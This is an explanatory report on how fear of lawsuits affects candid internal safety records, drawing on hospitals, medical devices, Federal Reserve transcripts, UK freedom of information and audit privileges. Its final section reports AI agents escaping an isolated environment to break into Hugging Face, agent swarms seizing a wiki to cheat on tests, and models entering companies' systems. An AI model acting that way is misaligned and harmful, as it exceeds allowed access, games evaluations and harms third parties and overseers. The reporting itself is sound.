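Lawsuits, investigations and leaks are how outsiders learned about Instagram's "a/c priv" hats, Google's auto-deleted chats and General Motors' list of words to avoid. The records show that some employees wrote less, or wrote differently, because they feared how opponents would use their words, but they can't show how common this is across companies.

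### Why the known cases give no rate

Suppose that 1,000 companies make household appliances, and that 100 of them discourage engineers from writing about hazards. Companies that handle hazards badly get sued more often, so suppose that opponents in lawsuits obtain files from 10 of those 100 companies but from only 9 of the other 900. Ten of the 19 sets of files would then contain evidence of the practice. Anyone judging the industry from court records would think that more than half of its companies discourage written warnings, when only a tenth do.

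The error can also go in the opposite direction. If a company avoids putting warnings in writing, plaintiffs have less to find, and some of them will settle cheaply or never sue. If opponents obtained the files of 1% of the 100 companies and 10% of the rest, they would find only one example among the 91 companies whose files they had.

These figures are invented, and nobody knows which version is closer to the truth. News coverage probably makes people favour the first, because a carmaker whose engineers wrote "defect" in a report and whose managers then repaired the part would hardly make the news.

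To measure how much the fear of lawsuits discourages candour, researchers would have to include unremarkable companies and estimate what employees would have written if they had felt safe. The interviews about data breaches helped with the first problem. No study seems to have solved both problems for product safety at technology companies, so the best evidence comes from neighbouring fields.

### Hospitals and malpractice suits

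In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, estimated that preventable medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year. It urged hospitals to collect and analyse information about their mistakes. Many doctors replied that malpractice suits made such openness impossible. Others thought lawsuits brought errors to light, and neither side had much evidence.

For *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform*, Schwartz (2013) interviewed 35 people, nearly all of whom managed risk or patient safety at hospitals. She also sent a survey to more than 5,000 members of a professional association and received 413 usable answers, a response rate of about 8%.

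Her interviewees recalled that hospitals used to tell staff to talk to nobody and stay away from the patient when something went wrong, but said the advice had reversed by about 2010. Of the 293 people who answered a question about apologies, 81% said their hospital had a policy of apologising when it concluded that care had fallen below the proper standard. Fewer than 5% of respondents said their hospital never or rarely used information from lawsuits to improve safety.

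Patients could still sue throughout this period, so the threat of lawsuits does not make secrecy inevitable. Hospitals were also under pressure to be open, because their accrediting body began requiring them in 2001 to tell patients about bad outcomes, and several hospitals found that honesty saved money. The University of Michigan's health system started admitting errors and offering compensation, and claims against it fell from 136 in 1999 to 61 in 2006. This compares one health system with its own past, so other changes may have contributed to the fall.

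Schwartz admits that the people who did not answer her survey may be the ones who believe lawsuits discourage openness. She also surveyed administrators rather than doctors, and a hospital's policy is a poor indicator of what its doctors do. In a separate survey at a children's hospital, about a third of doctors and nurses said they had reported fewer than a fifth of their own errors in the past year.

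Fear of lawsuits may not explain why doctors under-report errors. Doctors in specialties that patients rarely sue report no more errors than other doctors. New Zealand compensates injured patients without requiring proof of fault, and its doctors under-report almost as much as American ones. Employees at technology companies could also sometimes stay silent about safety problems for ordinary reasons, such as embarrassment or a wish to ship on time.

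These findings apply only partly to technology companies. An apology policy governs what staff tell patients, while chilling mostly concerns what employees write for one another. Some interviewees also credited the new openness inside hospitals to laws that keep internal reviews out of court. Hospital staff could discuss an error fairly confident that a plaintiff would never read the minutes, but the heater engineer has no such assurance.

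### What organisations learn from being sued

Lawsuits can also give a company information it lacked. *Introspection Through Litigation* (Schwartz, 2015) calls them "unsolicited audits by deeply dissatisfied customers". A complaint may describe an incident that no employee reported. The lawyers may find details that internal investigators missed, as a plaintiff's expert did at General Motors, and arrange scattered evidence into an argument that managers can follow.

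Few organisations make full use of the information in lawsuits against them. Schwartz found that most hospitals made some effort to learn from it, but officials in a group of 26 law enforcement agencies rarely collected it. She looked closely at five agencies that did. She thinks most police departments lack the incentives and staff for this work and do not regard lawsuits as a useful source of information.

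Lawsuits are also an unrepresentative sample of harm. Very few injured people sue, damages depend on how badly the plaintiff was hurt rather than how badly the defendant behaved, and lawyers on both sides exaggerate. Still, a study that counted only the warnings employees didn't write down would overstate the net loss, because it would miss what the company learned in court. A company can also learn less in court when its employees have kept fewer records. The people redesigning the heater app might first hear about the scorched test units from the customer's lawyers, but only if somebody had kept the test logs.

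### Medical devices before and after litigation

Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, measured what companies did after being sued. They followed 45 leading makers of medical devices from 1995 to 2020, using each company's applications to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a record of new products. They studied lawsuits that federal courts had grouped for joint handling, and counted 37 such groups, involving 16 of the companies and 215,483 individual cases.

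During litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, defendants were about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new product in the category concerned. Applications from other companies in that category also fell, but by less. The decline did not spread to other categories, and it ended soon after the lawsuits did. Patenting did not slow.

Devices that companies introduced during and after litigation were safer than earlier ones, judging by how often the FDA received reports of death or injury. The companies also seem to have put more work into safety technology, based on the text of their patents.

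Companies that attract lawsuits may differ from others in ways that also affect their product launches, so Galasso and Luo looked for outside events that made lawsuits more or less likely. One was the 2008 Supreme Court ruling in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, which shielded medical devices from state product-liability suits if they had passed the FDA's strictest review. Suits against those devices fell after the ruling.

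The other test used a database that the FDA never opened to the public. From 1999 to 2019, the agency filed some reports of harm there, covering about 100 categories of device. Plaintiffs were less likely to sue when reports went into this database than when anyone could search them. Both tests supported the link between lawsuits and fewer launches.

The database result is good evidence that accessible records lead to lawsuits, which is one premise of the argument about discovery exposure. However, the records were reports to a regulator rather than internal emails, and nobody measured how frankly the companies' engineers wrote. Safer products are not a substitute for that measurement, because a company could ban the word "defect" and still build a safer successor.

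Fear of creating evidence may explain part of the 40% drop. A redesign can suggest that the original product was defective, so lawyers advise caution about making one during a lawsuit. The data cannot separate this motive from the cost and distraction of the case. The safety result may also be misleading, because reports of harm come partly from manufacturers. If a company became more guarded about what it reported, its newer devices would look safer than they were. This problem affects patent data less.

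### Why studies of company forecasts disagree

Accounting researchers can measure disclosure more easily, because listed companies publish earnings forecasts. When a company conceals bad news and its share price later collapses, shareholders can sue. Skinner argued in 1994 that this threat leads managers to warn investors early. Rogers and Van Buskirk found in 2009 that companies published less after shareholders had sued them, possibly because managers had decided that even honest forecasts caused trouble.

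A later study of 654 lawsuits filed between 2001 and 2015 explains much of the conflict. It compared forecasts from the eight quarters before and after each suit with those of similar companies that had not been sued. The total number of forecasts fell, as Rogers and Van Buskirk had found, because the sued companies cut back on good news. They warned of bad news earlier and more often, and many that had never published forecasts began to do so.

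Researchers also use "litigation risk" to mean different things. Some look at companies that shareholders have sued, and others at changes in law that make suits more or less likely. In one theoretical model, the same threat of a lawsuit can have opposite effects. A manager with terrible news discloses it for fear of the penalty for hiding it. But investors who can sue expect compensation if they were misled, so they mark down a silent company's shares less, which makes silence more attractive to a manager whose news is only slightly bad.

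These findings are relevant to internal safety records mainly as a contrast. In a shareholder suit, the company is accused of keeping quiet, so an early warning usually helps the defence, although managers had given some warning in 374 of the 654 cases and shareholders sued anyway. In a product case, an engineer's written warning helps the plaintiff unless the company acted on it. Managers seem to speak up when the law punishes silence, as the penalty for not testing did in the heater company's calculation. The forecasts cannot show whether those managers also became more careful about the memos behind the forecasts.

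### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, provides the closest thing to a controlled test of what people say once they know outsiders will read it. Staff had taped meetings of its 19-member interest-rate committee since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, after a congressman put pressure on the Fed, most members learned that staff had kept typed transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and members expected it to do the same for future meetings.

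Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) tested the prediction with text analysis, comparing the four years before and after members learned that transcripts were being kept, for the 19 people who were members at the time. The corporate cases have no equivalent of the earlier transcripts, which record what members said when they expected no outsider to read it.

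In the debate about interest rates, members spoke up about 16% less often after 1993 and asked 29% fewer questions. They also used 30% more words and 45% more numbers. They seem to have moved from arguing with one another towards delivering prepared statements.

Fed staff began lightly editing the transcripts at about the same time, which may have removed some short interjections, and the economy also changed. To account for both, Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with veterans, because newcomers have more need to build a reputation. Newcomers cut back their interjections and questions in the policy debate far more than veterans did, and became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan. But they cited more data and raised a wider range of subjects in the earlier part of each meeting, a review of the economy for which they could prepare.

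Colleagues, Greenspan in particular, then took up the newcomers' topics more than before. Hansen and colleagues concluded that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity. That conclusion is slightly less secure because, when they reran the comparison with a made-up date in October 1990, newcomers' use of numbers in the economic review changed by a similar amount, although that change was not statistically significant.

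The members worried about their reputations five years later, not about damages in court. They also could not turn off the tape recorder, whereas a company can stop taking minutes, so the study bears most directly on organisations that have to keep a record. At a safety review with compulsory minutes, a junior engineer might bring better test data but be less willing to ask an awkward question.

### Freedom of information in Britain

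British ministers and officials have more choice about what they write down. Since 2005 the Freedom of Information Act has let anyone request records from public bodies, subject to exemptions, and several prime ministers have complained that it discourages frank discussion.

Researchers at University College London's Constitution Unit interviewed 100 people about the effect of the UK's Freedom of Information Act on central government, and another 20 for a project on policy-making. According to the UK Government's *Note of mtg between Lord Burns and Prof Hazell* (2015), Robert Hazell described the results to the head of an official review and distinguished three things that people call a chilling effect: less thorough advice from officials, less frank discussion among ministers, and poorer official records.

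Ministers firmly believed in the chilling effect. Officials were less sure, and thought it unlikely that anyone would request a given piece of advice. Hazell found no strong evidence that the Act had directly caused any of the three. He attributed poorer records partly to smaller budgets and the switch to electronic files. In *Disruptive or beneficial?*, Worthy and Hazell called the chilling effect a myth.

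Jack Straw, a former home secretary, told a parliamentary committee that he knew of departments holding meetings without minutes for fear of disclosure under freedom of information law. The law firm Kingsley Napley reported that the Constitution Unit's interviews suggested written records were sometimes less full and frank than the advice itself. MPs on the Justice Committee found very limited evidence of a chilling effect but accepted that there might be a problem, "at least of perception", according to Local Government Lawyer's *MPs reject wholesale reforms to FOI regime despite "chilling effect" claims*.

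Worthy (2025), in *As the Freedom of Information Act turns 20*, distinguishes officials from politicians. Officials told researchers that they would get into more trouble for lacking a record than for having one. He adds that use of the exemptions protecting policy advice has not risen sharply. That is weak evidence of candour, because advice that was never written down doesn't need an exemption. The exemption for policy formulation applied to only 7% of the requests on which central government used any exemption between 2007 and 2010, according to the UK Government's *Post-Legislative Assessment of the Freedom of Information Act 2000*.

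Worthy sees signs of a real chilling effect among senior politicians. An inquiry into a failed heating subsidy in Northern Ireland found that people had deliberately kept no record of meetings to frustrate freedom of information requests. The Covid inquiry obtained a message in which the Welsh politician Vaughan Gething said he was deleting a group's messages because "they can be captured in an FOI".

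Interviews have the same weakness as the hospital survey, because officials have good reason to deny leaving things out. But the difference between officials and politicians is plausible, and it resembles the pattern at Meta, where the evidence of lawyers' editing was strongest for slides going to senior executives. Employees who would be in trouble for a missing record have a reason to write one. The reassurance that few documents will ever interest a requester applies less to technology companies, because a single product lawsuit can cover an engineer's whole mailbox.

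### A test for technology companies

To settle how lawsuits affect candour at technology companies, a study would have to count separately the problems a company writes down, knows about and repairs, because it can write less while knowing and repairing just as much.

| What to count | What a change would reveal |
|---|---|
| Written hazard reports per 100 product tests | Whether engineers record less |
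| Share of reports naming a part, a cause and a possible injury | Whether softer wording removes information |
| Share of safety meetings with minutes | Whether decisions leave a trace |
| Safety studies proposed, changed and refused | Whether the company looks less |
| Share of safety messages that include a lawyer | Whether warnings move into privileged channels |
| Days from first warning to repair | Whether customers are worse off |

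Researchers would also need a moment when discovery exposure changed for reasons unrelated to the company's own products. A lawsuit against the company is a poor choice, because a dangerous product may have caused both the suit and any change in the reports. A leak is little better, because any change in the reports could come from fear of bad publicity as well as fear of litigation. The best event would be an unexpected ruling against another company that made a common kind of record easier to obtain, as *Capital One* did for breach reports.

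The comparison group could be inside the same company. Suppose the heater company has one team designing for American customers and another designing a model it sells only in Germany, which has no equivalent of American discovery. Before the ruling, each team files 40 hazard reports per 100 tests. A year later the American team files 26 and the German team 36. Something other than the ruling reduced reports by four in both teams, so the ruling's estimated effect is a fall of ten, or a quarter of the original number.

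The American heaters might have become safer, so an independent laboratory would have to test both models. Researchers should also repeat the comparison using a made-up earlier date for the ruling, as Hansen and colleagues did, to check whether the teams were already diverging. To find out whether phone calls had replaced the missing reports, they could ask engineers who joined after the ruling to list their product's known hazards and compare the answers with the laboratory's findings.

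Google's switch to preserving chats in February 2023, a change much like the one at the Federal Reserve, may allow a rough version of this test. If Google kept counts of messages, researchers could see whether employees under a litigation hold chatted less after the switch than colleagues whose chats still disappeared. Much of the earlier text is gone, so they could not see whether the messages became more guarded, and few of the chats would concern dangerous products.

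The main obstacle for researchers is getting access to companies. A company that let them count its unwritten warnings would be creating a new record for plaintiffs to request. A regulator or a court-appointed outsider could collect the data without relying on the company's goodwill. For example, the independent auditor in Meta's settlement with the states could count how many studies of teenagers the company's researchers propose each year, and how many the company refuses or changes.

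## Legal protection for candid self-examination

Companies might open their files to researchers more readily if plaintiffs could not obtain the results. Legislators and judges have given hospitals, pilots and polluting factories some protection of this kind, on the theory that people examine their own mistakes more honestly when nobody can use the findings against them. Researchers have also measured what happened after factories received this protection.

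### The self-critical analysis privilege

In 1970, a federal judge refused to make Doctors Hospital in Washington, D.C., hand over the minutes of staff meetings about patient care. The plaintiff had requested them in a malpractice suit over Frank Bredice's death there in December 1966. The staff held the meetings only to improve treatment, as the hospital's accrediting body required, and the judge thought that disclosing the minutes without a showing of "exceptional necessity" would end the meetings.

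*Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* was the first ruling to recognise a self-critical analysis privilege, which protects an organisation's candid review of its own failings. Foley & Lardner's *Can the Self-Critical Analysis Privilege Protect Sensitive Company Product Evaluations?* sets out the test that courts have since developed. The test requires that the organisation carried out the review itself, that the public has a strong interest in such reviews, that disclosure would be likely to discourage them, and that the organisation expected to keep the document confidential and did so.

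The heater engineer's March email would probably not be protected, because it was an ordinary message about a fault. If the company later convened a panel to examine how the fault had reached customers, the panel's minutes would have a better chance of protection.

Even courts that accept the privilege often protect only the opinions in a document and allow discovery of the facts. In a 1984 New Jersey case, an injured employee wanted his company's internal report on the accident. The court protected the passages on whether the company should change its procedures, but not the account of what had happened.

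Most federal appeals courts that have faced the question have declined to recognise or apply the self-critical analysis privilege. The Ninth Circuit gave the main reasons in *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), where an injured employee had asked for a safety committee's minutes and the company claimed the privilege. The court thought discovery would rarely, if ever, lead companies to cut back on routine safety reviews, because the reviews prevent accidents and the lawsuits that follow. It noted that carmakers had kept reviewing safety even after the *Grimshaw* verdict against Ford. This is fair evidence that the reviews continued, but it doesn't show how frank they were.

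Trial courts have disagreed about whether to recognise the self-evaluative privilege. Foley & Lardner describe a case in which American Airlines successfully invoked it. The judge in *Morgan v. Union Pacific Railroad*, a 1998 dispute over a railway's post-accident reports, complained of a "vast array of inconsistent decisions". Lindsay and Solbakken's *Dispelling Suspicions as to the Existence of the Self-Evaluative Privilege* describes the privilege's "badgered existence" in New York's federal courts. A company has to decide what to write years before any judge rules, so such unreliable protection can do little to encourage candour.

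### Hospital reviews

State legislatures gave hospitals firmer protection by passing laws that shield the work of peer review committees, in which doctors judge one another's treatment of patients. Georgia's statute wrote the *Bredice* result into law. The protection varies by state. In one New Jersey case, the judge protected a committee's opinions but offered to read the files privately to see whether the plaintiff had a particular need for them.

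In 2005 Congress passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act, which lets hospitals send reports and analyses of errors to federally listed patient safety organisations. These organisations collect material from many hospitals and advise on prevention. Plaintiffs cannot obtain that material or use it in court, and the protection also covers a hospital's own deliberations about what to report. There are narrow exceptions, including one for evidence of a crime.

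The patient's medical chart, bills and other original records stay open to discovery, as do documents that the hospital keeps for another purpose, such as reports required by state law. Doctors and nurses can still testify about what they did. Hospitals and patients have fought over which records are protected. In 2004, Florida's voters gave patients a constitutional right to see records of adverse medical incidents, and in 2017 the state's supreme court held that the federal Act did not override that right.

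It is unclear how much these laws have achieved. Some of Schwartz's interviewees said the laws had increased openness, but many doctors and nurses still do not report their own errors.

Peer review privilege also suits medicine better than it would suit product design. An injured patient usually has a chart that records the treatment hour by hour, so a good deal of evidence remains without the committee's minutes. A customer whose heater burned has only the heater and the company's records, so a similar privilege could withhold much of the evidence.

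### Pilots' reports

In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System was created after a plane crash. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports of their mistakes and near misses to NASA, which runs the system so that they don't have to confess to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA's staff remove the names and publish what other crews could learn from. The FAA promises not to use the reports for enforcement, except in cases involving a crime or an accident. A pilot who broke a rule unintentionally and reported it within ten days can usually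 also avoid a fine or suspension, although the violation stays on record.

Plaintiffs lose little evidence, because flight recorders, control-tower tapes and maintenance records exist whether or not a pilot reports. A separate law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash out of suits for damages, but lawyers can use the facts its investigators collected.

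Trout and colleagues describe the NASA system as highly effective at improving safety. It is well used, but the number of reports doesn't show what share of errors pilots keep to themselves. The system also deals mainly with an individual's fear of punishment by a regulator, whereas a manufacturer's lawyers worry about what a jury will make of the company's own files.

### Environmental audits

Many factories audit their own compliance with pollution rules. An audit that finds a violation also documents it, so factory owners face much the same dilemma as a company testing its products. In 1993, Oregon passed the first state law to protect such audits, and 26 other states followed, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) page *Cooperation With Government Agencies Under Environmental Audit Privilege/Immunity Laws, Rules, and Policies*.

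Some of these laws grant privilege, which keeps the audit report out of administrative and civil proceedings and, in a few states, criminal ones. Others grant immunity, which cancels the penalty for violations that a company finds and reports. Most states with such laws offer both.

The privilege usually does not cover information that another law requires the company to report, and a company generally loses the privilege if it doesn't correct the violations it finds. ALEC's model law, the *Environmental Audit Privilege and Qualified Disclosure Act*, excludes companies that wilfully disregard environmental law or repeatedly break it. It also lets state officials ask a judge to read the audit report privately and decide whether they may have it.

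The EPA opposed state laws that made environmental audits privileged, and in 1995 it offered companies an alternative. If a company finds a violation through its own audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it within 60, the agency drops the part of the penalty that reflects how serious the violation was. It can still collect the money the company saved by breaking the rules. The policy excludes repeat offenders and cases of serious harm. The EPA also promises not to request audit reports routinely, but this doesn't bind a neighbour who sues the company.

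The National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed 988 manufacturing facilities about their audits in the late 1990s. Two EPA officials, Stoner and Miller (1999), reported the results in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws*.

| | States with an audit law | States with only an audit policy | States with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities that audited | 78% | 82% | 80% |
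| Facilities that audited four years earlier | 74% | 76% | 73% |
| Auditing facilities that had ever disclosed a violation they found | 28% | 29% | 29% |

None of the differences between groups of states was statistically significant. Among managers who knew their state had an audit law, 62% said it had made no difference to their programme. In states with such laws, 47% of facilities that did not audit cited concern that regulators might obtain a report, although the laws were meant to remove that concern.

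The EPA paid for the survey and had opposed the laws for years, but it did not write the questions or conduct the interviews. A more serious limitation is that about three-quarters of facilities conducted audits before most of the laws took effect, so the share that did had little room to rise. The survey also did not measure how thorough or frank the audits were.

A later study, *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008), tracked toxic emissions from 93 industries in all 50 states from 1989 to 2003. It compared emissions with and without each kind of law, allowing for lasting differences between states and industries and for national trends. Privilege reduced emissions by about 16% in one version of the analysis and 8% in another. Complete immunity raised them by about 12% and 5%.

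They argue that privilege and immunity both encourage audits, which catch leaks early, but that immunity also removes much of the penalty for polluting. The published version, *Self-Policing Statutes* (2013), again found that privilege tended to reduce pollution.

The result is encouraging for privilege, but the evidence for it is fairly limited. Of the 26 states that had adopted either protection, 20 had adopted both, so the analysis has to rely on the other six and on differences in timing to separate the effects. In a state with both, the two estimates nearly cancel out, leaving a fall in emissions of roughly 4%. The emissions figures also come from the factories' own reports.

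The two studies are compatible. Guerrero and Innes did not observe any audits, but inferred from the pollution figures that companies were examining themselves more closely. If privilege made companies more candid in the audits they already conducted, emissions could fall without more facilities auditing.

Stoner and Miller think that the threat of inspection does more than confidentiality to encourage companies to audit themselves. In 1996 the EPA wrote to 22 small steel mills in the Midwest, offering reduced penalties for violations they disclosed and announcing inspections for the following year. Twelve mills disclosed violations. In the survey, 90% of facilities said that finding problems before an inspector did was a very important reason to audit. The threat of inspection works much like the penalty for not testing in the heater example.

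### Taylor's proposal for product tests

In 1993 Paul Taylor, then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed extending the *Bredice* privilege to manufacturers. His article, *Encouraging Product Safety Testing by Applying the Privilege of Self-Critical Analysis*, addresses the problem that a company can reduce its risk of punitive damages by not testing.

One of his examples is a 1991 case against the tractor maker Deere. An engineer who chaired a safety committee had examined the part of a combine harvester that farmers clean out by hand. In the kind of memo that safety committees exist to produce, he wrote that a turning blade could cut off a finger, called this a "remote possibility", and described a change to the blade that would prevent it. A farmer later injured his hand. The court held that the memo alone allowed a jury to conclude that Deere knew of the danger. The farmer was awarded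 $650,000 in compensation and punitive damages that the judge reduced to $28 million.

Taylor illustrates the incentive with a calculation. Suppose a set of tests costs 10 and has a 25% chance of reducing accident costs from 300 to 100. The company expects to save 50 in compensation, so testing leaves it 40 better off. If the test records also raise the chance of a punitive award of 100 from zero to 50%, the company expects to lose another 50. Testing would then leave it 10 worse off, so it does not test.

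The example depends heavily on that 50%. Below 40%, testing is still worthwhile. The example also assumes that the company faces the same odds whether or not it acts on the results, which seems unlikely, since courts have less reason to punish a company that finds a danger and fixes it. Taylor himself cites a study in which courts allowed punitive damages in only seven of 359 product cases. He replies that the threat also raises settlements, which were 60% higher in one insurance sample and nearly 150% higher in another when plaintiffs asked for punitive damages. But plaintiffs probably ask for them more often in the worst cases, which would settle for more anyway.

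He also has little direct evidence that companies test less. In a late-1980s survey of chief executives, about a fifth said that liability costs had led them to discontinue product research. The survey did not cover why or whether the research concerned safety.

Taylor proposed a privilege for safety tests and design evaluations that would apply only to claims for punitive damages. The heater customer could still use the test logs to show that the heater was defective and recover her losses, but she could not use them to show that the company knew about the defect. He wanted the privilege to cover facts as well as opinions, because otherwise engineers might record "gut feelings" instead of data. He also opposed exceptions because he thought a company unsure of its protection would not run the tests.

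Plaintiffs usually seek compensatory and punitive damages in the same suit. A judge would therefore have to hold the trial in two stages, or tell jurors who had read the logs to disregard them when deciding punitive damages.

### What injured people would lose

In *Dowling*, the Ninth Circuit said that shielding product reviews from discovery would create a "nearly insurmountable barrier" for plaintiffs who have to prove malice. Richard Grimshaw's suit against Ford illustrates the problem. Under Taylor's rule, he could still have recovered compensation, but he might well have lost his punitive damages without Ford's crash test results.

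Taylor would probably accept that drawback for the sake of better testing. But the same rule protects both a company that tests to improve its product and one that reads the results and does nothing. A federal court in Indiana made a similar objection in 1985, when it refused to protect a manufacturer's product evaluations. It thought the privilege would let manufacturers cover up critical evidence about defects.

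Some courts have tried to remove the advantage of ignorance without shielding any documents from discovery. Maryland's highest court held in 1992 that a company "actually knows" of a defect if it wilfully refuses to find out. This rule covers a company that ignored evidence somebody brought to it but, as Taylor points out, not one that took care never to produce the evidence. A few courts went further and allowed punitive damages where a company should have known of a defect. Taylor considered judges and juries badly equipped to decide which tests a manufacturer ought to have run, and regulators better placed to do it.

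Protecting a report also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. In the state survey, most facilities that conducted audits had never disclosed a violation they found, whether or not their state had an audit law, though some may have fixed the problem without reporting it. General Motors had written warnings about its ignition switch for years before it recalled the cars. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) treats looking for violations and correcting them as separate problems that need separate incentives. Some audit laws address both by withdrawing privilege from a company that leaves a violation uncorrected. Taylor's proposal has no such condition.

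### Safe harbours for AI companies

An outside audit would give an AI developer a frank record of its weaknesses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts with access to confidential information check the safety and security of the leading developers. Each report would recommend repairs. The company's board and senior executives would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary. Data-breach lawyers often avoid commissioning such reports because plaintiffs could use the recommendations.

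A safe harbour is a rule that protects people who meet stated conditions. The paper's glossary describes one for organisations that audit themselves, disclose what they find and correct it, which is close to the EPA's 1995 bargain. But its formal recommendation on safe harbours is for auditors and outside researchers. An auditor may fear that a developer will sue over a critical finding. A researcher who probes a chatbot for dangerous behaviour may fear that the company will close the account or take legal action for breaking its terms of service. Protecting them would produce more outside scrutiny but would not make developers more willing to write down their own doubts.

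Brundage and colleagues are wary of shielding developers themselves from liability. They say any shield should be "very carefully scoped", and that the case for one is strongest where a user deliberately misuses a system in a way the best available precautions could not have prevented. They think a broad shield in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting developers that join a private oversight scheme from tort claims, meaning ordinary injury suits, over harm caused by users' misuse. Weaker versions could cover only incidents below a limit, such as $500 million in property damage, or could presume in the developer's favour unless a plaintiff rebutted the presumption. Developers could still face claims under statutes, including consumer protection suits like the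 one the District of Columbia brought against Meta.

This works differently from the privileges for hospitals and product tests. It would make a damaging memo less harmful to a developer in a misuse case, but the memo would stay open to discovery in every other suit. Developers would have as much reason as before to be careful about what their staff wrote, because a memo could still be obtained in a suit over a chatbot that harmed its own user.

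Trout and colleagues, writing about insurance for AI systems, want legislators to assign liability more clearly but warn against "blanket immunity in exchange for certification against a standard". Guerrero and Innes's pollution figures give that warning some support, since emissions rose under complete immunity. An AI company is very different from a chemical plant, but it too could have less reason to prevent accidents if a certificate shielded it from liability for them.

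They also want the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency without regulatory powers, to run an anonymous database of AI incidents, modelled on NASA's. They doubt voluntary reporting would be enough, because developers are unlikely to share near misses that could damage their reputations, even anonymously. They want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents.

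## AI developers: what is known and which records the law requires

Trout and colleagues doubted that AI developers would volunteer their near misses, but in the second half of 2026 some developers published detailed accounts of their models breaking into other organisations' computers. State attorneys general soon used OpenAI's accounts against the company. The episode is a fair test of whether the threat of legal action keeps AI companies quiet in public, but it is much weaker evidence about what their employees write to one another.

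### Little direct evidence from inside the companies

No public record seems to show an AI developer's staff leaving a safety concern unwritten, or its managers dropping a safety study, for fear of a lawsuit. Google taught employees to copy lawyers into sensitive emails, and Meta's lawyers edited research on teenagers. Both companies also build advanced AI models, so the same practices may have spread to the people who test those models, but no public document shows this.

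The lawsuits that have exposed AI companies' internal files have mostly been about copyright and corporate control. In one, authors sued OpenAI, which had deleted two datasets built from pirated books. OpenAI first said it had deleted them because it no longer used them, then claimed that its reasons were privileged. In November 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered it to produce messages about the deletion, including some with its in-house lawyers, because a company cannot state a reason and then call it confidential. OpenAI said it would appeal. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that publicly explained why it had cancelled a safety test, although Judge Williams thought that Meta had not waived privilege through its more general public denials.

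Elon Musk's suit over OpenAI's move away from its non-profit form exposed notes that Greg Brockman, the company's president, had written for himself in 2017. Judge Gonzalez Rogers quoted them in January 2026 when she let the case go to trial. The notes were about money and control of the company, not safety, but they show that opponents in a lawsuit can obtain a private diary, which one commenter on *The 6D effect* had suggested as a compromise for worried engineers.

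Families who sued Character.AI, a maker of chatbot companions, and its partner Google agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury could see the companies' internal messages.

Florida has made the most direct accusation. In June 2026 it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of "suppressing internal safety warnings", according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, an announcement from the Florida Attorney General's Office. No court has yet tested this claim. In the same announcement, the attorney general also accused the company of ignoring warnings from inside and outside. That is a different failing, because a company can ignore a warning only if someone gave it.

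The closest thing to direct evidence comes from an incident involving a German-language wiki. Earlier in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, took over the dormant site and used it to cheat on tests. Some OpenAI investigators wanted to look into a broader pattern of such activity. In a Reuters passage quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, four people familiar with the matter said that others at the company, including legal advisers, resisted. A spokesperson replied, "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false."

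Willison called the denial quite narrow. It covers one incident, while the sources had described attempts to widen the inquiry, so both accounts could be true. Even if the sources are right, the advisers may have feared regulators or bad publicity more than plaintiffs, or may have thought the company had enough to deal with. The investigators also already knew there was a pattern to investigate.

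### What prompted OpenAI to disclose

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that an agent it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agent had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. On 26 August OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models) and Redwood Research, published technical reports on the attack, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. In September Anthropic published an account of four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real companies' systems during security tests.

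These documents are candid by the standards of General Motors or Meta. But OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days after it happened. Since the victim already knew, OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet, so we can infer little from the disclosure about what it would have done if only it had known.

A letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI dictated the terms of the outside review and let the reviewers see data on only one week of the agents' activity.

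The wiki incident is a better test because the wiki's owners had not raised the alarm. OpenAI officials learned about it weeks before the public did and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The company confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, according to Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026).

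OpenAI said it had handled the two events under different procedures, treating the Hugging Face incident as a security breach and the wiki incident as one more example of misalignment, meaning that a model acts against its developer's intentions. It said that nobody had a clear standard for reporting misalignment and that it was "past time" to write one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The distinction is reasonable up to a point, but the wiki incident also affected a third party, because the agents left roughly 18,000 posts on its website.

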